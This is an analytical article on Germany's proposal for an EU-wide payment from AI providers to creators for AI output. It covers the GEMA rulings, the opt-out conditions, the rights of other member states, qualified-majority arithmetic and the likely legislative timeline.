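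The November request had left open how AI companies should pay creators. The German government may already have had its own answer when the culture ministers met, because the consultation closed on 3 November. Different parts of the government were also responsible, since Weimer's office deals with culture and the justice ministry handles copyright.

The government had not published the paper by 28 November, when Cornelißen described it. Nearly everything known about its content comes from dpa's report, which gives no rate and no draft legal text.

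### Why charge for output?

Justice minister Stefanie Hubig had outlined the idea on 9 November at the annual copyright conference of Initiative Urheberrecht. According to Cornelißen, she wanted payment to depend on where an AI system generates content, "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output".

An author can rarely prove that a developer trained on her work. If every provider owes money for its output, she no longer needs that proof, and she could be paid without going to court even if her book left no visible trace in a chatbot's answers.

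The other reason is that foreign law may govern training abroad. But Hubig argued that EU law applies to generation in the EU wherever the developer trained the model, so a company could not avoid the payment by moving its training to another continent.

This argument works only if the law treats AI output as generated where the user is. When someone in Cologne asks a chatbot for a story, the chatbot may generate it on a server in Iowa. If the server's location counted, providers could move that computing abroad as well. The government probably means the user's location, since Schwarzkopp reports that it wants rights holders to get "a fair share of the value created" through the use of AI systems in the EU.

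### GEMA against OpenAI and Suno

Two judgments of the Munich Regional Court show both of Hubig's problems. GEMA won its case against OpenAI on 11 November 2025 (Initiative Urheberrecht, *Neuer Wind im politischen Diskurs*, 2025). ChatGPT had reproduced well-known German lyrics in response to simple requests, and the court ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. GEMA could therefore prove its case from the output alone. It is unclear whether the judgment has become final.

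GEMA won a second victory on 31 July 2026, in its case against the music generator Suno. The case concerned hits including "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", and the court barred Suno from using certain songs (n-tv, *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen*, 2026). Suno also has to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). But Hubig pointed out that the court had applied American law to Suno's training because it took place in the United States.

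In Germany, a losing party normally has one month to appeal after the court serves the full judgment, so Suno, which was considering an appeal, has probably decided by now. Its decision is not known.

GEMA won both cases with famous songs that the systems had reproduced closely. A composer of film music or advertising jingles may have contributed just as much to the training without the systems reproducing a recognisable melody. An output payment could reach that composer, which is its main advantage over lawsuits.

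### How the payment would work

Suppose a customer in the EU asks a chatbot for a crime story. The payment would work roughly as follows:

1. The service writes the story. If the law treats such stories as competing with human works, the provider owes money for generating it.
2. The provider pays a collecting society. It would probably pay for a whole year at once, based on its revenue or the amount of content it generated, since billing each story would cost more than it brought in.
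3. The society deducts its administrative costs and divides the rest among the rights holders who qualify.

Nobody has to show that the story resembles a particular book or that the provider trained on it.

Only rights holders who make their works available for training free of charge would qualify. If the novelist opts out, she gets nothing from the common pot and has to negotiate her own licence. Schwarzkopp gives Warner and Universal as examples of companies that have already done this. Warner made an agreement with Suno, and Universal made one with Suno's competitor Udio.

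The government's reason for this condition has not been reported, but it is probably to stop authors from collecting the output payment and also charging for training. In return for paying, AI companies would also get a large body of works that they could use without negotiating. Cornelißen thinks the government wants to make the scheme attractive to small rights holders who would never get to negotiate with an AI company.

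The condition fits badly with the reason for the payment. If machine-written crime stories take readers away from human novelists, they do so whether or not those novelists allowed training. An author who opted out may lose as many sales as one who did not, but only the second would receive compensation. In practice, the output payment would be a fee for training that providers pay once they earn money from the model.

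It is also unclear what an author has to do to qualify. If not opting out is enough, millions of people would have a claim without knowing it, and the societies would have to find them. If authors have to register their consent, many would miss out because they had never heard of the scheme.

Often someone other than the creator would make the choice. For example, a screenwriter who has sold her rights cannot decide whether AI companies may train on the film. If the producer opts out to sell a licence, the screenwriter may lose the output payment without getting a share of the licence fee.

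Composers may be in a similar position with GEMA. LG München I's *Endurteil v. 31.07.2026* (2026), the Suno judgment, quotes agreements that give GEMA the exclusive right to use members' music in AI systems, including for training and "in the output". If GEMA opts out for its whole catalogue, a composer who would prefer the payment may be unable to choose it. These arrangements can differ between composers, though. According to the same judgment, one had no such agreement with GEMA, and two co-authors, Marian Gold and Bernhard Lloyd, authorised GEMA separately around the beginning of March 2026.

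### What might one author get?

The figures in this example are invented. A large chatbot provider earns €2 billion a year in the EU, and according to a survey, 40 per cent of this revenue comes from content that competes with human works. The rate is 3 per cent, and half the money goes to writers.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that counts | 40% of €2 billion | €800 million |
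| Output payment | 3% of €800 million | €24 million |
| After administration | less 10% | €21.6 million |
| Writers' share | half | €10.8 million |
| Average per writer | divided by 300,000 qualifying writers | €36 |

The novelist would get €36 a year from this provider if the society paid everyone the same. A developer might offer her, say, €2,400 for a three-year licence to train on her book, or €800 a year, but most novelists will never receive such an offer. If she thinks only about money and expects at most one licence, she should opt out only if her chance of getting one is above 4.5 per cent.

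Her decision also depends on what providers and other writers do. If ten providers of this size paid into the scheme, she would get €360 a year, and opting out would make sense only if she had at least a 45 per cent chance of a licence. If half of the other writers opted out, those remaining would each get about twice as much, because the total depends on the providers' revenue. The providers would then be paying the same amount for far fewer works, and would presumably ask for a lower rate.

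The scheme would therefore probably divide rights holders by bargaining power. Large music companies and publishers with valuable archives would opt out and sell licences, while most individual authors would take the payment. The payment would help people who get nothing from licensing today, though not by much at the rate assumed here.

### Proof of compliance and easier opt-outs

The government also wants every provider that offers a model in the EU to prove that it complies with EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. The AI Act does not require providers to prove to an individual author that they left her book out of the training data.

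This duty may be worth more than the output payment to authors who opt out. The developer would have to show that it respected the novelist's opt-out, perhaps with records of when its crawler collected each file and which rights reservations it checked. But the reports don't specify who would examine this proof. If the developer only had to send an authority a general description of its procedures, the novelist would gain little.

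Schwarzkopp doubts that the duty can do much about tools already in wide use. That is a reasonable worry, because a developer that kept no records in 2023 cannot produce them now. The law could require such a company to retrain its model, pay for past use or leave the market, but nothing suggests that the government has chosen one of these options.

Germany also wants to make it easier for rights holders to opt out and to check whether companies have respected their opt-outs. This would remove one weakness of the scheme. If opting out is difficult, some authors will qualify for the payment only because they failed to reserve their rights, and the government could hardly call that a free choice.

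### What would news publishers get?

A separate part of the paper is about the visitors and revenue that media publishers lose to AI summaries. According to Cornelißen, the government asks for a review of whether EU copyright law has gaps in this area and whether publishers can enforce the press publishers' right.

Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Kommt ein EU-Vergütungsmodell?* describes the aim as better protection for media companies. For now, though, the government is asking for little more than the Commission already promised in its July reply to the Parliament.

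The output payment could in principle also help newspapers, because a chatbot's summary of the article about the swimming pool competes with that article more directly than a machine-written crime story competes with any one novel. But the rule on who qualifies concerns training, and the chatbot looked up the article after its training had ended. The reports don't explain what would happen if a newspaper allowed training but refused retrieval, or the reverse.

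In 2025 the German states had instead jointly called for a statutory right to payment for the use of content in AI training, so that journalism could continue to finance itself, according to a document from the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. They also wanted stricter transparency rules than those in the AI Act. A payment for training would be easier to link to a particular newspaper's articles, but it would again raise the question of which country's law applies.

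### Where did the idea come from?

Collecting societies had suggested something similar a year earlier. Robert Staats, a managing board member of VG Wort, presented it on 10 November 2025 at the previous conference of Initiative Urheberrecht. In his slides, *KI Regelungsansätze* (Staats 2025), he argued that generative AI would be inconceivable without protected works, in both training and output. He sketched a right to payment that would not depend on whether the original work was still recognisable, and stressed that this was his personal opinion.

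In February 2026, GEMA argued before the culture committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, that AI-generated content increasingly competes directly with human works (GEMA, 2026). It wanted any payment model to cover AI output and thought collecting societies could play "an important role".

Hubig's wording is close to both proposals, and she spoke at the 2025 conference where Staats presented his. But as Cornelißen points out, there is no proof that the government took the idea from the societies. The societies would benefit from it, since they would administer a new and possibly large source of revenue.

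The idea also has supporters who would not administer the money. In February 2026, Katharina de la Durantaye, a law professor in Berlin, proposed a levy that collecting societies would pay out to rights holders, so that part of the profit from generative AI would go back to artists. *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (Senftleben, 2026) contrasts the trend towards individual licences with the possible advantages of collective payment.

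### Which content competes with human works?

The question is fairly easy to answer for a service like Suno, because nearly everything it produces is music. It is much harder for a general chatbot, because the same subscriber may use it to write a short story, a translation, a letter to a landlord and a spreadsheet formula. Cornelißen thinks an advertising text or a picture would probably count as competition, but finds it completely unclear whether software code or a list of test cases would.

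A court could not examine every answer separately. Even if it could, the content alone would not show whether a person had lost work. Someone who asks for a birthday poem would probably not otherwise have hired a poet, but a company that asks for 200 product descriptions may well have paid a copywriter the year before.

Legislators could instead set a share for each type of service, as in the invented example. Germany does something similar for private copying, where the charge on a type of device depends on how much people actually use it for copying. To get a rough but defensible figure, researchers could draw a random sample of chatbot requests, with the users' consent, and ask what those users would have done without AI. Without such research, collecting societies would claim that most output competes with human works, while providers would claim that hardly any does.

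The law would also have to settle how to treat companies that license their training data. Songs from a music generator trained only on licensed recordings would compete with human musicians just as Suno's do, so the company would apparently owe the full output payment on top of its licence fees. If the law let companies deduct those fees, large ones might design their licences to pay very little into the shared fund. Without the deduction, companies would have less reason to buy licences at all.

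### Who would set the rate?

The reports do not cover this. German collecting societies usually negotiate with associations of the companies that have to pay, and publish a tariff. If the two sides disagree, they can go to an arbitration board at the German patent office and then to court. This process took more than a decade for disputes about the private copying charge on printers and computers.

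Proposed rates vary widely. Mistral suggested a levy of 1.0 to 1.5 per cent of revenue, while GEMA presented a licensing model in 2024 under which providers of AI music would pay 30 per cent of their net revenue. In the invented example, the novelist would receive €12 a year at a rate of 1 per cent and €360 at 30 per cent. Music contributes much more to the value of a music generator than novels do to the value of a chatbot, so there are good reasons to set different rates for different services.

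An EU law would also have to set either one rate for all twenty-seven countries or separate national rates. With national rates, a provider might have to deal with dozens of societies. A single rate would be simpler for providers, but governments and societies would have to agree on the value of music, text and pictures in very different markets.

### Would users pay in the end?

Cornelißen expects providers to pass the payment on in their prices. In the invented example, the provider owes 1.2 per cent of its total EU revenue. If it passed all of this on, a subscription of €20 a month would rise by 24 cents, which few customers would notice. At a rate of 30 per cent, the same subscription would rise by €2.40, and some customers would look for a provider that did not pay.

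A spokesman for the justice ministry told the agency dts that authors should receive an appropriate share of the value that generative AI creates. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Urheberrecht*, he did not say how the government would enforce its plans, particularly against Chinese providers. He referred instead to upcoming EU-level consultations.

Courts and authorities have some power over a foreign company that sells subscriptions in Europe, but much less over a developer that puts a model online for anyone to download. A design agency could run that model on its own computers and generate thousands of pictures without any provider earning revenue from them. The law could make the agency pay, but then AI providers would no longer be the only ones paying.

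The government warns in its paper that new rules could make the underlying AI models more expensive or restrict their availability. Such a warning is unusual in a call for new rules and probably reflects a compromise between ministries. The warning seems exaggerated for the output payment alone if the rate is low. The duty to prove compliance is more likely to keep providers away, because a company that cannot document its training data could not solve that problem by raising its prices.

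### Does it fit international copyright law?

A payment for stories that contain nothing recognisable from any earlier book goes beyond what copyright traditionally protects. The EU could still introduce it, since the Berne Convention sets minimum rights for authors and allows countries to grant more.

The condition of free training may make the scheme easier to defend. Authors who opt out keep their exclusive right, so the EU would not be forcing them to accept money instead of refusing. For the others, payment would help answer the objection that Article 4 unreasonably prejudices authors. When governments added the three-step test to the convention in 1967, they accepted that fair payment can reduce such prejudice.

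A greater difficulty is who shares in the money. Under Article 5 of the Berne Convention, a country has to give foreign authors the same copyright protection as its own, including rights it introduces later. If the output payment is such a right, American and British authors could claim their share. They have written much of the English text that developers train on, so a large part of the money might leave the EU.

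Governments that dislike this could call the payment a general levy and spend it on European culture, much as Mistral proposed, but they would then have trouble describing it as a payment authors are entitled to. If the money went to a public budget, opponents could also call it a tax, and EU tax laws generally need every member state's agreement. Payment through collecting societies avoids that problem but makes it harder to exclude foreign authors.

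### How have creators, publishers and industry reacted?

It is unclear how the organisations most affected have responded to the paper. Their existing positions suggest that few would accept all of it.

Creators' groups would probably welcome the payment and object to the condition. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Leitplanken für generative KI* (2026), a February submission to the Bundestag, calls for an opt-in system, in which companies would need permission before training. The alliance later proposed its own payment for AI output, under which authors would keep the right to refuse training. The German government's version would pay them only if they gave up that right.

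Film authors have a particular reason to object, because they could lose the payment if a producer opts out. The Society of Audiovisual Authors had asked the Commission in June for a statutory right to payment for both training and output. The government could partly meet this request by giving individual authors a share of the output payment even if the producer opts out, but AI companies would then pay for works they were not allowed to use.

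News publishers have mainly asked for disclosure, a presumption of use and arbitration with large platforms. The duty to prove compliance would help them with the first two, but they would get only a review of the press publishers' right. Book publishers would want to know whether they share in the money or it all goes to authors.

Bitkom has already rejected levies because they are expensive to administer and companies might pay twice for content they had licensed. Both objections apply to the output payment. Mistral's position is closer to the German government's, since Mistral has itself proposed paying a share of revenue. But it wanted protection from liability in return, and under the German proposal it would still have to find and exclude the works of everyone who opts out, which it says it cannot reliably do.

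## How far do the member states agree with one another?

Within two years, many governments went from wanting to keep copyright law as it was to asking the Commission to change it. They agree much less on what the change should be. Germany needs support from other governments for its proposed output payment, because no government can pass an EU law alone.

| Date | Governments | Position |
|---|---|---|
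| December 2024 | 20 answered a questionnaire | Most saw no need for new legislation yet |
| December 2025 | 20 answered the questions on AI | Most wanted immediate further action |
| May 2026 | 8 | The EU should assess its copyright law thoroughly |
| 20 November 2026 | 15 | The Commission should propose a law as soon as possible |
| 3 December 2026 | 13 | The Commission should consider a statutory remuneration right |

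### Two questionnaires, two answers

Hungary chaired the Council in the second half of 2024 and asked the other governments about generative AI and copyright. Its summary, the Council of the EU's *Policy questionnaire on the relationship between generative Artificial Intelligence and copyright* (2024), records that most of the twenty respondents saw no need for a new legislative instrument "at this stage". They wanted the EU to apply the existing rules and watch the results first.

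Most member states believed that AI training goes beyond the text and data mining exceptions in Articles 3 and 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. If so, authors mainly need better enforcement of existing law. Other governments thought the exceptions did cover training.

The governments disagreed about whether AI companies should pay into a remuneration scheme, and about an EU-wide database of opt-outs. They agreed more about small European developers, which most governments wanted to protect from rules designed for much larger companies.

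When Denmark asked the governments similar questions in 2025, the result looked very different. The Council of the European Union's draft summary from that November describes a "strong majority" in favour of more measures on transparency and licensing. Twenty governments answered this part, and MLex's *Make adjustments to AI copyright laws, EU governments say* (2025) counts 21 that answered at least some of the questions.

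Opinion probably shifted, but by less than these results suggest. In 2024 most governments had declined a legislative instrument, whereas Denmark asked about "additional measures", which could also mean technical standards or a voluntary licensing platform. A government could have rejected the first and supported the second without changing its mind. The two chairs also framed the subject differently. Hungary asked what doubts remained "even though the EU legal framework provides legal certainty", while Denmark wrote of a growing inequality between copyright holders and the technology industry. Neither summary names the governments behind each view, so nobody outside the Council can check which ones changed position.

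The governments also knew little about the licensing market they wanted to improve. Half of those that answered in 2025 were not aware of any licence for generative AI in their country. Sixteen could not tell whether such licences covered only training or also the content a system produces. This lack of information is a good reason to ask for transparency, but it gives governments little basis for choosing a method of payment.

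Denmark's final paper listed seven possible changes, including a presumption of use, standard licensing terms, and a duty on AI providers to block requests likely to produce infringing content. The draft summary had mentioned a right to payment for AI output, but the final list did not include a statutory remuneration right. The governments that raised the right to payment remain unnamed. Germany may have been one of them, in which case it raised the idea a full year before Hubig's speech.

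The Council of the European Union recorded more hesitation about voice and likeness. Most governments were cautious about a specific EU right for performers, though many were interested in better protection against digital imitations. That caution may be why the November request, as reported, does not cover the subject.

### The eight states in May

Spain suggested the culture ministers' debate of 12 May 2026, according to the Spanish government's own account, La Moncloa's *Culture calls on European leadership to provide legal protection* (2026). Spain had probably already tried to act alone. In 2024, one government told Hungary that it was considering a royal decree on extended collective licences for AI development. A year later, one told Denmark that it had withdrawn a proposal on such licences for lack of support. Both descriptions fit a Spanish draft that the culture ministry abandoned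 in January 2025 after many creators objected.

Austria, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia joined Spain in a short note to the other ministers. In the version published by the Council of the EU, they quote the Parliament's March resolution at length but ask only for "a thorough assessment" of EU copyright law and a discussion of possible proposals. This was easy to sign because the Commission was already reviewing the law, and a government that signed could still conclude afterwards that nothing needed to change.

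Some ministers went further in the debate. Portugal asked for transparency and fair remuneration, and Croatia, which had not signed the note, wanted a "fast and targeted" revision of EU law. Latvia, which had not signed either, thought the existing rules did not deal with generative models. Agence Europe reports that all the states that spoke supported Spain's approach. GESAC called the support broad, but ministers with doubts may have kept quiet because there was no vote. Virkkunen, answering for the Commission, said she was willing to consider new measures for creators.

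France was hardly involved. Its culture minister was absent and its delegation took little part, as Szczepanski reported at the time.

### From eight to fifteen

France, the Netherlands and Poland had signed the German request by November, though none of them was among the eight states that signed the May note. Germany, Austria and Spain signed both. It is unclear whether the other five May signatories (Estonia, Greece, Portugal, Slovakia and Slovenia) also signed in November. They probably had little reason to leave, but the November request went further than the May note and asked for an actual proposal.

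The addition of France and Poland matters more than the increase from eight states to fifteen might suggest, because together they have about 105 million inhabitants and population counts when the Council votes.

Culture ministers, who are usually the ministers most sympathetic to authors and musicians, made both appeals. They would not necessarily negotiate the law, because the Council's copyright experts work under the ministers for competitiveness, who also deal with industry and research. A culture minister's signature may therefore be weak evidence of what the same country's economics ministry thinks.

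### The thirteen states in December

The latest appeal came two weeks after the culture ministers' meeting. On 3 December, thirteen states led by Germany asked the Commission to change the copyright rules, according to the Albanian report *Trembëdhjetë vende të BE-së kërkojnë që kompanitë e inteligjencës artificiale të paguajnë* (24 ore, 2026). The Brazilian report *Treze países da UE pedem que empresas de IA remunerem criadores* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) describes the aim as guaranteed payment for artists, writers and musicians.

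Press reports differ on how strong the demand is. Satellifacts reports that the thirteen called for a revision that would oblige AI companies to pay creators. The Slovak news agency TASR, in a report carried by Teraz.sk, says they asked the Commission to *consider* a statutory right to remuneration. A government that is unsure about such a right could sign the milder text to have the Commission study it, but could hardly sign the stronger one. TASR's wording is more specific about the legal instrument and is probably closer to the original.

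TASR's report also ties the payment to the use of works in developing AI, which does not match Germany's own output payment, made public six days earlier. The agency may have simplified a broader text. Or Germany may have accepted wording that leaves the method open to win over governments that want AI companies to pay for training. If so, the thirteen agree that the law should entitle creators to payment, but not yet on what the companies would be paying for.

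It is unclear where the thirteen states presented their call, and only Germany can be named with confidence as one of them. The call may have come from the ministers responsible for copyright this time, rather than the culture ministers, which could explain any difference in the governments involved.

The drop from fifteen states in November to thirteen in December is therefore no evidence that two states changed their minds. Perhaps all thirteen had also signed in November, and the other two did not want to go as far as a statutory right. That would be a sensible position for a government that prefers negotiated licences, and governments had already disagreed about remuneration schemes in 2024. But the December group may equally include states that did not sign in November, in which case more than two of the original fifteen did not join it. Only the two complete lists would show how much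 of the difference the narrower demand explains.

### Which states have held back?

Twelve states did not sign in November. Some of them may have joined in December, but the partial lists do not show which states signed neither text.

Italy is the largest state whose position is unclear. It probably did not sign in November, since reports named Austria and the Netherlands, and Weimer's office would hardly have left out the EU's third most populous country. A missing signature does not necessarily mean opposition, since Romania spoke in favour of the German initiative at the meeting, and Latvia and Croatia had supported change in May.

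No government is known to have given a public reason for staying out. The best evidence is what three unnamed governments told Denmark in 2025. They accepted that there were transparency problems but wanted to see how the AI Act's new duties worked before adding others. They also feared that technology would overtake a law written too soon. One government, perhaps one of the three, wanted to wait for pending court cases.

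Some of these reasons have weakened. Courts in Munich have since decided two of GEMA's cases, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers in August 2026. But four months of enforcement is not much experience, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled in the Like Company case. The worry about outdated rules has arguably grown because AI has developed so quickly, though it is a stronger objection to detailed technical rules on opt-outs than to a general right to payment.

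### Would fifteen votes be enough?

The Council needs a qualified majority to pass a copyright law. At least 55 per cent of the member states, or 15 of 27, must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The fifteen states would meet the first condition exactly.

For the second, they need about 292.8 million inhabitants out of 450.4 million, using Eurostat's figures for 1 January 2025. The six known signatories already come close:

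| State | Population in millions |
|---|---|
| Germany | 83.6 |
| France | 68.6 |
| Spain | 49.1 |
| Poland | 36.5 |
| Netherlands | 18.0 |
| Austria | 9.2 |
| **Total** | **265.0 (58.8% of the EU)** |

The nine unidentified states would have to add about 28 million. Three possible combinations show how much depends on who they are:

| The other nine signatories | All fifteen, in millions | Share of the EU |
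|---|---|---|
| The nine smallest of the remaining states | 284.8 | 63.2% |
| The eight smallest and Romania | 298.4 | 66.3% |
| The other five states from the May note and the four smallest of the rest | 299.2 | 66.4% |

The fifteen would thus lack the population they need only if nearly all of the nine were small. They would have enough if the nine included Romania, or any two of Belgium, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Portugal and Sweden. They very probably do have enough, but perhaps not by much.

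If any of the fifteen states left the group, even Malta, and no other state replaced it, the law would fail with only fourteen in favour. Replacing a large state is harder. If the last combination in the table is right, and Romania then replaced Poland, there would still be fifteen states in favour, but they would represent less than 63 per cent of the population.

### How could other states block a law?

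Any thirteen states can block legislation by withholding their support, because the remaining fourteen are one too few to pass it. A smaller group can also block it if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, about 158 million people. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

Blocking a law takes at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy, which together have 47 per cent of the EU's population, would need one more. The eight states that signed the May note have 38 per cent and could block a law together.

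The thirteen states behind the December call are too few to pass a law with a statutory remuneration right, but they could block one without it. They may not want to, since they would also lose any transparency and enforcement measures in the law. A government that only asked the Commission to "consider" payment seems especially unlikely to reject a whole law for leaving it out.

### A signature is not a vote

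There is no legislative text yet, and none of the signatories has promised to vote for a particular one. A government may want more transparency but find the presumption of use too harsh on its start-ups, or want creators to be paid but reject a scheme that sends much of the money abroad. Governments also change, and France elects a new president in 2027, probably before the Council could vote on a text.

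The vote on the 2019 Copyright Directive shows that governments can share a general wish to protect authors and still disagree on legislation. Nineteen of the then 28 member states voted for it. The Netherlands and Poland, which signed the November request, voted against, and Poland later asked the Court of Justice to annul part of the directive. Estonia and Slovenia, two of the eight states behind the May note, abstained. These governments had various objections, including to the rules for online platforms, so their votes do not predict what they would do about AI. But the directive, like the request, had broad aims that few governments opposed, and it lost the support of several over particular articles.

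The Commission's first draft will matter a great deal because, under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council generally needs unanimity to amend a proposal against the Commission's wishes. If the Commission proposed only measures to encourage licensing, fifteen governments could not add a statutory payment on their own. They would have to persuade the Commission to accept it, or threaten to withhold their votes.

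## When could a law be proposed, and when would it apply?

The Commission plans to present its draft between April and June 2027, a schedule it set before the fifteen states made their request. If the Parliament and the Council then take as long as they did on the 2019 Copyright Directive, the new rules would apply from about March 2032. A quicker negotiation could bring that forward to 2031, or to 2030 if the member states also get less time to write the rules into national law.

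### What the Commission had already begun

The Commission opened its call for evidence on 13 May 2026, the day after the culture ministers' debate in Brussels, to gather material for the review of the 2019 Copyright Directive and for a new law with the working title "Directive enhancing the copyright environment for European creativity and innovation". The Greek copyright organisation OPI reported at the time, in *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform* (2026), that the Commission expected to present a possible proposal during 2027. The EU's publications office already has an entry for a *Proposal for a Directive enhancing the copyright environment*, but this is probably a preparatory document, since Cornelißen reported on 28 November that the Commission had not yet presented a draft.

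The Commission's call for evidence closed on 25 June, the date given by OPI and the law firm CMS. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *Industry weighs in on EU copyright reform*, reported on 26 June that it had closed the day before. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes call for evidence* (2026), an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives 10 June, exactly four weeks after the call opened. Such calls usually last four weeks, so either the Commission extended the deadline or Digital Policy Alert assumed the usual one. Clarke-Williams counted 442 responses, while Initiative Urheberrecht reported 432 in July.

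According to CMS's *Is the EU’s copyright legislation fit for purpose in the AI context?* (2026), the Commission asked about three AI topics:

- how well the text and data mining exceptions work;
- whether the EU should act on licensing, enforcement and payment, and how it could also give AI developers easier access to protected content;
- whether performers need more protection against AI imitations of their personal characteristics and performances.

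An external study supports the review of the 2019 directive, and a survey for it was already under way in May, according to The Brussels Times' *Generative AI and piracy reshape EU copyright debate in new review* (2026). The review also covers the directive's rules on authors' contracts. A finding that these rules have done little for screenwriters who sign away their rights would strengthen the argument for a payment that authors cannot waive.

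The second round, the targeted consultation, ran from 29 September to 3 November. Satellifacts' *Droit d'auteur : consultation sur l'IA générative et le piratage* (2026) reported that the European Commission was considering "targeted changes" to EU copyright law, which suggests amendments rather than a complete rewrite. Three of the six subject sections in the Commission's questionnaire concern generative AI: one is general, one covers licensing and enforcement, and one covers imitations of performers. The others cover pirated live events, recordings by musicians from outside the EU, and research.

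If the Commission puts all six subjects into one directive, a dispute over football streams or payments to American musicians could delay the rules on AI. Combining them could also help, because governments with little interest in AI might support the law for its other provisions.

### Did the request move any date?

The European Commission published its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) on 4 November, sixteen days before the culture ministers met. The programme promises "a broader digital transformation package" and support for creators, but its passage on digital policy gives no dates and does not mention copyright. Cornelißen reports that the programme sets the second quarter of 2027 for a package of laws that also affects copyright. The Commission usually lists such dates in an annex. No other report confirms the quarter, though it fits what OPI reported in May.

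There is no sign that the November request moved this date. The only known change was a delay before the request. When Initiative Urheberrecht wrote to the Commission in June, it expected the proposal in the first quarter of 2027, though the alliance may have been too optimistic.

The fifteen states' request is more likely to prevent a delay than to speed up the proposal. The dates in the Commission's work programme are targets, which it often misses. A commissioner who wanted to postpone a difficult copyright law until the autumn would now have to explain the delay to more than half of the EU's governments.

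Two later political appeals set no date for a law. The thirteen states made theirs on 3 December. On 1 December, the European Parliament's culture committee had adopted a recommendation on the Commission's planned AI strategy for the cultural and creative sectors. Schlinger (2026), in *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten*, reports 21 votes in favour and three abstentions. The centre-right EPP Group says in *Europe must put human creativity at the heart of its AI ambitions* (2026) that artists must be able to keep making a living from their talent. The committee had almost certainly started this work before 20 November, because such texts take months to draft and amend.

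The Commission can use the strategy to announce funding, guidance or future proposals, but it cannot use it to make AI companies pay authors, because the strategy will not be a law. No publication date is known.

### From the consultation to a proposal

Before the Commission proposes a law of this size, its officials normally write an impact assessment. They describe the problem, compare several solutions with doing nothing, and estimate what each would cost and whom it would help. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body inside the Commission, then checks the quality of the draft assessment. If the board rejects it, the officials must revise and resubmit it, which can take months. Other departments comment on the legal text, and then the commissioners adopt it together.

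The Commission has just under eight months for this between the end of the consultation and the end of June 2027, which is tight but realistic. For the 2019 directive, it closed its last consultation in June 2016 and presented the proposal three months later. But it had been working on that reform for years, and had finished a first general consultation in March 2014.

The timetable favours simple measures. Officials can estimate fairly quickly what it would cost AI providers to fill in a more detailed template. Germany's output payment would take much longer to assess, because nobody has good figures for the competing content or for the number of rights holders who would qualify. The Commission could leave the payment out, postpone the whole proposal, or include a general right to payment and let collecting societies and AI companies argue about the rate later.

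### What the 2019 directive suggests about the timing

The Commission presented its *Proposal for a Directive on copyright in the Digital Single Market* (2016) on 14 September 2016, and the Parliament sent it to the legal affairs committee, according to the European Parliament's *Modernisation of European copyright rules*. The committee and the governments then worked on separate versions, and the governments agreed on theirs in May 2018. In July the full Parliament refused to let the committee start negotiations, and it did not approve a revised text until September.

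Representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated in private meetings known as trilogues and agreed on a compromise in February 2019. The Parliament voted on it on 26 March (Valais, *European Parliament*, 2019), and the Council approved it in April. The directive is dated 17 April 2019 and entered into force on 6 June. Member states had until 7 June 2021 to transpose it into national law (Eubelius, *EU copyright*, 2019).

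The directive was adopted 31 months after it was proposed, and the member states then had almost 26 months to transpose it. The table applies these intervals to a proposal in mid-June 2027 and compares them with some alternatives.

| Case | Proposal | Adoption | National laws due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 Copyright Directive | September 2016 | April 2019 | June 2021 |
| New directive at the same pace | June 2027 | January 2030 | March 2032 |
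| Same pace, but proposal six months late | December 2027 | July 2030 | September 2032 |
| Adoption before the European elections, two years for transposition | June 2027 | April 2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Adoption before the European elections, one year for transposition | June 2027 | April 2029 | Mid-2030 |

The European elections in June 2029 are the main obstacle. The outgoing Parliament will probably hold its last full session in April, so a law proposed in June 2027 would have about 22 months to pass, nine fewer than the 2019 directive took. The Digital Markets Act took only 21 months from proposal to adoption, but governments agreed more closely about that law than they do about how AI companies should pay authors.

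Elections can also speed up legislation. In 2019 negotiators knew they had to finish before the May election, and the Parliament approved their compromise two months before it. But a proposal that slips to December 2027 would leave only 16 months, and many MEPs might then prefer to leave it to their successors.

A proposal can continue even if the Parliament doesn't finish work on it before the next election. The unfinished work formally lapses, but the new Parliament can decide to resume it, and any position the full Parliament has already adopted remains valid. The proposal would still be delayed by several months while new MEPs took their seats and chose their committees. The new Commission, which would probably take office in late 2029, could also withdraw it.

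The last stage is less predictable than it looks in the table, because many governments transpose directives late. In July 2021 the Commission opened proceedings against 23 member states that had not reported full transposition of the 2019 directive, and Poland finished only in 2024. Until a state transposes a directive, an author there generally cannot rely on it against a private company. The novelist's first payment might come even later, since a collecting society would first have to agree on a rate with the AI companies and identify who qualified.

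The EU could avoid this stage by passing a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, as the AI Act does. However, the Commission's working title suggests a directive.

### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice may rule in case C-250/25 while the Commission is still writing its proposal. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news portals, alleges that Google used its articles to train the models behind Gemini, and that the chatbot reproduced the articles and made them available to the public several times between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024.

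The court in Budapest suspended the case and referred four questions on the interpretation of EU law to the Court of Justice. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* dates the referral to 3 April 2025 and the hearing to 10 March 2026. Two of the questions are whether training involves a reproduction that needs the publisher's permission and, if so, whether the mining exception in Article 4 allows it anyway. The other two are about whether the chatbot's answers reproduce a press publication or make it available to the public.

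Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges on 3 November not to answer the questions about training. He cited the lack of evidence, and also that Article 15 protects press publications only against online uses, which in his view do not include training a model. The second reason would apply to any news publisher.

Szpunar nevertheless offered the view that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works without payment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He cautioned that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional and that he might refine them in later cases.

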